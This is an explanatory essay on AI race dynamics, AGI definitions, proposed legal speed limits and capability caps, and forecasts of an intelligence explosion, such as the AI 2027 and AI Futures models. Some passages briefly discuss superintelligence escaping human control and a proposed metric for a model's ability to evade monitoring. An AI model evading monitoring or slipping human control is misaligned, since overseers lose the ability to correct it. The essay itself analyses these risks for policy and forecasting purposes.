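A single training run is even easier to schedule once its designers have fixed the amount of computing. Suppose a run needs 10^27 operations and a laboratory has 200,000 chips that each manage 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 10^20 a second, so the run takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Breakdowns will add some time, which planners can roughly estimate from past runs. The new model can't speed up the run that is producing it. But planners can't tell from the schedule what the model will be able to do, or how much it will help with the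 next one.

Project methods could even work for AI research as a whole if feedback proves weak. Suppose the speed of research is 1 + p/50 after p years' worth of progress, so that ten years' worth makes it 20% faster. Ten years of work then takes 9.1 years, and a planner who ignored the feedback would be wrong by less than a year. Yearly updates would correct most of that error. The planner would still have to specify what the ten years of work were meant to produce.

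## Is AGI a finish line?

AI companies and governments often describe AGI as the goal of AI development, and themselves as racing to reach it first. In this finish-line model, development has one defined end state, so the main things left to predict are who will reach it and when.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first proper AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of what the other teams do afterwards.

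If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se, because the team gets s instead of s(1 − e). But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and it now takes an extra risk of ε in those races, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

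s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster in several cases, all with µ = 1, which means that the largest possible gap in capability between two teams equals what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
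|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. (If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can help. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others.)

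Surprisingly, more information makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. The industry now seems closest to this case, since companies publish their benchmark scores and the best systems from OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in September 2026. Taken literally, the model implies that the leader would have dropped nearly all its precautions.

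That hasn't happened, so the model must leave out something that rewards caution. One possibility is recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits choose the company for some responsible practice, and that rivals become more interested in the practice when they lose candidates over it. He also accepts that commercial competition pushes the other way.

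### What if first place is worth less?

Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, but any other reason to mind a rival's success, such as a large prize for coming first, has the same effect in the equations. If the second team to build AI would do almost as well as the first, e should be small. With five teams and µ = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.2 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to zero when nobody knows any team's capability, and from 83% to 39% when everyone knows them all. Much of the danger therefore comes from the assumption that the race has one finish and that the first team to reach it gets most of the prize.

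A contest without a finish line is still dangerous. The model has a single gamble, whereas a continuing contest adds another with each generation of AI. If each of ten systems had a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten would avoid it would be about 60%. But developers could learn from smaller accidents along the way, which a single gamble doesn't allow.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace makes a different objection, that people can race even when racing doesn't serve their interests. Grace imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing a rival city pull hard is not evidence of either.

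The race model can represent this worry. Winning with a safety level of s is worth s, while losing to a rival with a safety level of 0.9 is worth 0.9(1 − e). If e is 0.5, losing is worth 0.45, so a team that could win only by lowering its safety below 0.45 should let the rival win. If e is 1, losing is worth nothing, and even a reckless attempt to win is better. A government that wants to race therefore has to compare how bad a rival's success would be with how bad a disaster would be. Grace complains that people skip this comparison and use the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination.

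Coordination could greatly benefit even selfish teams (e = 1). In the five-team case with no information, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning and a one-in-five chance of succeeding if it wins, so its expected payoff is 0.04. If all five chose complete safety, each could expect 0.2, five times as much. But each team would then gain by cutting its own precautions a little, so they would need an enforceable agreement.

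### Would anyone know when AGI had arrived?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its use contributed to a quick end to the war. They expect AGI to be neither as easy to recognize nor as immediate in its effects.

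To show why, they imagine a much more competent version of o3, OpenAI's then-new reasoning model. It always finds the right web page and can run any code it needs, so it plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. Such a system would meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it, and it would probably fail at many real jobs.

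Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better definitions don't solve the problem. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets that definition depends partly on the world around it, so laboratory tests can't settle the question. For example, no AI, however capable, can do the whole job of a medical researcher unless people let it run experiments on patients. Other definitions require a system to understand the world as people do, which is hard to observe. Benchmark definitions are easy to apply, but they encourage developers to build systems that pass the test without being useful.

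They also expect the economic effects to be slow. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread, because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. If a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would therefore have no reason to do anything in particular in response.

This argument about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals but much less so for AI research. An AI company can use a new model the day it finishes training, with no customers to persuade, and Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to unlimited speed-ups, because data collection, computing costs and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas would all limit it. But they accept that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it. They add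 that AGI might arrive long before recursive self-improvement or long after it, so watching for AGI is a poor early warning.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "AGI" was once useful but no longer is. In the early 2000s, "general" distinguished a hypothetical system from the narrow programs of the time, which might only read zip codes or filter spam. People meant different things by AGI, but all of them were far off, and progress toward one was roughly progress toward the others. AI is now far above human level at some tasks and far below at others. If it had improved evenly, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people declared that AGI had arrived, while others still expected it to take a decade or more.

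Toner recommends naming a specific change instead of saying "AGI". Examples include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion; AI as adaptable as people, which could permanently eliminate many jobs; AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips; and conscious AI. These could happen years apart, and each calls for different preparations. The specific terms are also imprecise (a laboratory with one remaining human reviewer might or might not count as fully automated), but they make it clearer what people disagree about.

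### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and the companies' agreements came to include a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers what happened to that clause.

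The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. According to documents that journalists described in December 2024, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit can be measured, but it depends on paying customers and running costs as well as capability, so a fairly ordinary system might meet this threshold and a brilliant one might not.

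Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) then announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier.

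In April 2026, fixed dates replaced the remaining terms that depended on AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run through 2032, though no longer exclusively, and that OpenAI would make revenue payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Microsoft presented the new terms as more predictable, which they are. A date is a better way to end a contract than AGI because two companies can agree that it has passed without agreeing on what intelligence is.

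### Can an early lead last?

A race without a clear finish could still have a lasting winner. The US government's AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", compares the competition with China to the space race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, answer that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. A military lead in AI would be temporary unless the leader used it to disable its rival permanently, by conquest or a sufficiently terrible threat. Arbel and Tokson think politicians should say so openly if that is what they mean by winning.

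They also argue that knowledge of AI leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it had built it. But the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train their models on a rival's outputs. Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-printing machines, but those depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are much harder to copy.

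Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think the future could be different, because the leader's AI would be building better AI while its rivals still relied mostly on people. Arbel and Tokson reply that this advantage would last only if growth were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns.

The growth equation dA/dt = kA^r makes the condition more precise. Suppose two companies follow the same curve, with k = 0.7 per year, but one starts three months later. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's.

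| Months since the leader started | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| 24 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.67 |
| 33 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 11.1 |

If the follower is always three months behind, the leader keeps the same proportional advantage under exponential growth, as Arbel and Tokson's reply implies. With a growth exponent above 1, that advantage grows until the follower has less than a tenth of the leader's capability. Diminishing returns don't rule this out, because r can be above 1 even while ideas are getting harder to find.

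The trend in the last column can't continue for long, since the curve reaches its asymptote after 34 months. If both companies then reach the same limit, the follower gets there three months later and the gap closes. The leader would have to use its advantage during that short period to make it permanent, so the outcome again depends on what it would be willing to do. The period would be shorter if the leader's work leaked and longer if it stayed secret.

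### Thresholds that begin something

A lead at one particular moment could therefore matter a great deal, even if AGI is a bad name for it. The most plausible such moment is when AI research becomes fully automated. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does its share of the work instantly, a laboratory in which people still do 10% of the work runs ten times as fast as one with no AI. At 5% it runs twenty times as fast, and at 1% a hundred times. If AI took over one more percentage point of the work each month, the speed-up would rise from tenfold to twentyfold in five months, and to a hundredfold in only four more.

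Shortages of chips and slow experiments would probably limit the speed-up well before then. Still, the example shows how research could speed up quite suddenly even if the AI itself improved smoothly, because automating the last few tasks that people do affects the pace more than automating all the earlier ones.

A threshold of this sort marks the start of faster change. Fermi's reactor crossed one when its chain reaction became self-sustaining. The Manhattan Project comparison is misleading in a way that Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss. Unlike the first bomb, which didn't help to design the second, the first AI that can run a laboratory would presumably start work on its successor.

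### Banning an end state or limiting the pace

Legislators can forbid an end state or limit how quickly companies move. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, mainly takes the first approach. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason magazine's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

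A ban makes sense to somebody who thinks that nobody can build superintelligence safely at any speed. But regulators would have to recognise the forbidden system in time. If the law applied only to AI that beat people at nearly everything, AI might automate AI research first, and the fastest change could begin before anyone had broken the law. A law that listed precursors would apply earlier, but it might also cover existing products, which is the complaint in Reason's title.

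In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The November sequel proposes a law with five elements, including external evaluators inside AI companies and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

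The main speed limit is a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

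Such a wait puts a floor under the generation time. Its effect depends on how long the rest of the feedback loop takes.

| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% longer | 49% longer |
| 1 month | 47% longer | 4 times as long |
| 1 week | 3 times as long | 14 times as long |

A fixed minimum wait between models would hardly slow a company that already needs half a year for each one, but it would greatly slow a runaway loop. It also would not require a definition of AGI. If every improvement were subject to the wait, there could be no vertical asymptote. But the rule would not limit how much each generation improves on the last. Older models could keep doing research during the wait, and a company might improve its AI without releasing a new model. Regulators would still need a threshold for what counts as a new model, although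 a mistake about it would be less serious than a mistake about a permanent ban.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, which doesn't depend on AI having bad goals, is that something far beyond people's understanding "may also be beyond our control". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

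This approach partly resembles both of the others. Like the bill, it sets a level that AI must not pass, but the level moves when the safeguards are ready. It would amount to a ban if the safeguards were never ready, and it would hardly slow companies that could easily meet the conditions. Its effect therefore depends mostly on the tests and who applies them.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limits that move need a measure that companies share. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which comes from the pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly right but thought it much better than limiting compute alone. Companies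 now seem to be making large gains by using compute more efficiently, and a limit on compute wouldn't account for those gains.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with three objections to basing a limit on loss, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, which should have made it stronger.

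Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its loss by adjusting how it arranges training or formats the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to improve a model. A separate problem is that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling, but not the losses themselves. A single limit couldn't apply to both unless they agreed on a common test.

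The first objection is very strong against a limit based on loss alone, but it is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements from the start. Kaplan would also combine several measures, covering a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would share the data with OpenAI and others. The last measure is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion because it tracks the feedback itself and could provide warning of an acceleration without anybody having to decide whether the system was AGI.

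Sharing such data could make the race more dangerous. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and in the race model, teams take more risks when they know one another's positions. But that result assumes that each team chooses its safety level alone. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust needed for an agreement, and companies can't enforce a shared limit if they can't see how close the others are to it.

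## How do current forecasts model an intelligence explosion?

To predict when an intelligence explosion will happen, forecasters need to know how much AI is speeding up AI research (one of the measures on Kaplan's list) and to estimate how that speed-up will grow as AI improves. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines the two in one simulation. Its forecasters, including Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, updated their dates three times in 2026, moving them earlier each time.

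### The AI 2027 scenario

The simulation replaced an earlier model the group built for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates all its coding and then builds superintelligence, both in 2027.

The year 2027 was never the whole group's median forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's authors. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year and because changing it would have been inconvenient. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the story as about an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland argues that a detailed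 story is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

### titotal's criticism

The timelines model behind AI 2027 extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon until AI could do the work of the best human programmers. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

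If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 and the one after that 4.9. An endless series of these doublings would take 60 months in total, ten times as long as the first. Almost any starting level therefore leads to nearly the same date. The table uses a time horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, as the assumed milestone.

| Time horizon at the start | Months needed if every doubling takes six months | Months needed if each doubling takes 10% less time |
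|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86 | 47 |
| 1 minute | 121 | 53 |
| 1 second | 157 | 56 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an AI system whose starting time horizon is 3,600 times shorter would reach the milestone less than ten months later. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, a system starting from one hour would need 62 months. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the assumed percentage, which nobody had measured, and hardly at all on the starting time horizon that METR had measured.

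The forecasters chose this curve because they expect AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of any length. The time horizon would then be infinite, so the curve has to steepen somewhere. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't establish when the steepening starts or how strong it is. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that defends this kind of modelling, agrees that the curve looked suspicious. Its author had already set the probability of such growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* is less sympathetic to titotal and argues that the critique sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

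The forecasters also replied that a flawed model is worth publishing if it is the least bad one available, because others can then see where a forecast comes from and improve on it. Lifland soon released a revised version, and the group admitted that a graph it had shared showed the wrong curve.

The shape of the curve still mattered in the model the group published that December. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the forecast date for full automation of coding was 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and 2034 if it didn't. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the recent pace, the date was 2030.

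### How the AI Futures Model works

The new model converts each level of effective compute into two research skills: coding, which determines how quickly a laboratory can set up experiments, and research taste, which determines how much it gets out of each one. Research taste means judgement in choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Lifland's median estimate is that a top researcher gets about four times as much out of each experiment as a typical one.

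The laboratory's findings make its AI software more efficient, although each further gain takes more research than the last. Greater efficiency raises the effective compute of the next AI system, which is therefore better at both skills and speeds up research again.

The main milestones mark changes in what limits the speed of this loop. Before the Automated Coder, the speed at which people write code partly limits progress. Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less because the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments. People still choose those experiments, so the pace depends mostly on how quickly AI acquires the taste to choose them well. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all the human researchers unnecessary. After that, every improvement in AI's taste improves the whole research staff.

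The model uses the same formulas before and after each milestone, and a simulation continues past all of them until capability levels off near the limits of intelligence. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a later milestone, covers nearly all cognitive work and not only research. The AI Futures Project describes the model's conversion of research skill into general ability as very rough.

To find out whether the loop would accelerate without more chips, the forecasters divide the time each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes by the time the previous doubling took. They call this ratio b. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, b is below 1 and the doublings get shorter. In the AI 2027 model, b was about 0.7. In the median case of the new model, b is 1.2 if only taste improves, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the first five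 take 17 months in total with a b of 0.7 and 45 months with a b of 1.2.

With Lifland's estimates, b was below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Growth in chips could still cause a fast takeoff in some of the other simulations. Some of the model's inputs come from data, but the rest are guesses. Kokotajlo considered it the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusted its forecasts of takeoff speed less than its forecasts of when coding would be automated.

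With Lifland's median estimates, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027, while the new one predicted it in December 2031. About one year of the difference came from updated estimates of the inputs, another from slower expected growth in chips and staff, and another from counting the compute that experiments need. The remaining two years came from expecting less help from AI before it could do all the coding.

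Part of that last change corrected clear mistakes. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, which amounts to setting β to zero in Jones's equation. It also had a bug that made AI too helpful too early.

### The updates of April and August 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that newly tested models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo also changed an assumption that rested more on judgement. After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one year.

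In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the group's own scenario with events and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

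If the 65% pace continued, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the pace varied widely between predictions, and averaging them individually, without first grouping them into categories, gave 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that for the measure closest to the feedback loop, AI's speed-up of software research, the forecasters' own estimate was only 17% of what they had predicted.

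By July, more data had raised the overall grade to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Stretching the timeline this way assumes that real progress will keep the same pace relative to the scenario, even as progress in the scenario accelerates. The grade mostly measures the early part of the scenario, when feedback has had little effect, so it provides little evidence about how strong the feedback will become.

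The August update also made the model less dependent on time horizons. It added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The forecasters preferred the uplift method. Its simplest version subtracts 1 from the uplift to isolate AI's contribution, and assumes that this contribution keeps doubling at a steady rate.

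Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The present uplift is uncertain, though. A METR study had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

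All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date in the full model, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But the same person chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admitted that they might have been biased without realising it.

The August forecasts for the Automated Coder differed mostly in how late it might come.

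| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### The surprise in November

METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance by November. When the group reproduced the course of AI 2027 in its model, the speed-up reached 1.7 only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The speed-up was therefore about five months ahead of a scenario that the forecasters had considered too fast in August.

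All the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. They reached these figures by comparing the full model with several simpler methods.

| Method | What it extends | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
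| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | The growing effect of each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, filtered | Simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line projection for research taste is the most informative of these because it still gives a date in 2027 while assuming that automation will not speed up progress any further. A forecaster can therefore doubt that feedback will get stronger and still expect automated research soon, provided the recent pace continues and the estimate of AI's current research taste is about right.

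The forecasters got February 2027 by keeping the old model and discarding every simulation that didn't match the new speed-up. This is a standard way to use new evidence, but it is fragile when the evidence was so unlikely under the model, because the few remaining simulations have unusual combinations of inputs. If the real fault was in the model's structure, those simulations may match November for the wrong reasons and then be inaccurate for later dates. When the forecasters also required simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because the remaining simulations had typically been accelerating faster than that.

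The forecasters considered whether different inputs or a different model structure would explain what went wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. They did infer that each point on the Epoch index must recently have added more to research speed than the one before. That suggests a problem with a change they made in December 2025, when they lowered their estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding, which pushed their dates back by two years. They were right to include diminishing returns, but if METR's estimate is correct, the new model underestimated AI's early help.

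### Objections to a date in 2027

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks AI may have caused much less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR attributed to it. METR didn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. If compute for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast.

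Tadepalli infers this extra compute from what a sensible company would do, and Anthropic hasn't published the figure. If the extra compute exists, it also affects the forecast, because a company can increase the share of its chips used for experiments only until it is using all of them. Progress would then stop getting faster from this source unless the company kept buying more chips.

A second objection concerns how much AI helps each researcher. Tadepalli had earlier found that making every researcher seven times as fast would raise overall progress by a factor of about 1.6. But a company whose researchers were sped up that much should prefer losing 98% of them, or 91% of its compute for experiments, to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to use the latest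 AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of only 1.3 times per researcher, which would make overall progress 10 to 12% faster.

That figure probably underestimates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant and OpenAI's question didn't ask about working without AI. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Even so, the claim about losing 98% of researchers is a good way to test any large reported speed-up, because managers can say whether they would accept the trade.

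Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks that forecasters who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting. The recent record supports this to some extent. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews the previous 18 months and finds that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

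Lifland deliberately lengthened the model's timelines to allow for unknown mistakes. That adjustment had worked well for the AI 2027 model, but in 2026 the timelines turned out to be too long. Forecasters can't assume that the factors a model omits will slow progress.

### Models with a different structure

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, builds on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain as a reference point to estimate the compute needed to train AI as capable as a person. Davidson divides AI research into many tasks and estimates the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of them and AI that can do all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and the remaining gap closes faster.

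For example, suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute initially grows tenfold a year. Without feedback, closing the gap takes four years. If the growth rate (measured in factors of ten a year) rises steadily as the gap closes, reaching three times its starting level by the end, it takes 2.2 years. In such a model, the size of the gap determines how long society has between noticeable automation and full automation. A date for AGI alone does not show how long that period is.

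Adding this feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and with the actual figures his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. So even a model that represents feedback well can be wrong by a decade because it starts with the wrong growth rates.

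GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, estimates the compute needed for AGI and the automation of research in much the same way. Its median settings give AGI in 2034. The AI Futures Project prefers to base its forecasts on current AI systems rather than the brain, and notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model progress after full automation well. It also expects a fast takeoff to come mainly from better research taste, whereas Davidson's later work on software explosions models better AI as more workers.

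In all these models, AI research sets the pace. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by contrast, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it ends in superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended work.

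Tadepalli raises a related problem with the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies can't collect internally, and METR's report covers only AI research. The report therefore gives people who already expected AI to stall at this step no reason to change their forecast. Faster AI research could still help, for instance by enabling AI to learn from less data, but the AI Futures Model includes little evidence about how much.

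The AI Futures Project and Kapoor's group could both be right, because "timelines" can refer to several dates. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when an AI system exists, when it affects the physical world, and when people can no longer change the course of events. People could lose that ability before most of the visible effects appear.

### What a forecast should report

The median is the least informative part of the August table above. The three forecasters' medians for an Automated Coder were up to 26 months apart, but their 90% dates were 40 years apart. Those late dates represent futures in which some limit holds for decades. A distribution over growth rates would make the disagreement easier to interpret. The share of simulations with b below 1, 38%, is part of such a distribution. A reader who thinks ideas get harder to find faster than the forecasters assume can see which simulations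 to discount.

The time between milestones needs its own forecast. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance within three years. Halstead later gave a 25% chance that the step from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes at least six months regardless, to allow for delays that a mathematical model might miss. A government that needs two years to prepare would learn more from these figures than from a more precise date for the Automated Coder.

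Forecasters should also rerun their models with stronger and weaker feedback, as the AI Futures Project lets anyone do on its website, and publish the results side by side. They should also state what they assume about policy. Since August, the group's dates have described what would happen if companies went as fast as technically feasible. The group wants companies to slow down, so it hopes these dates will turn out to be wrong.

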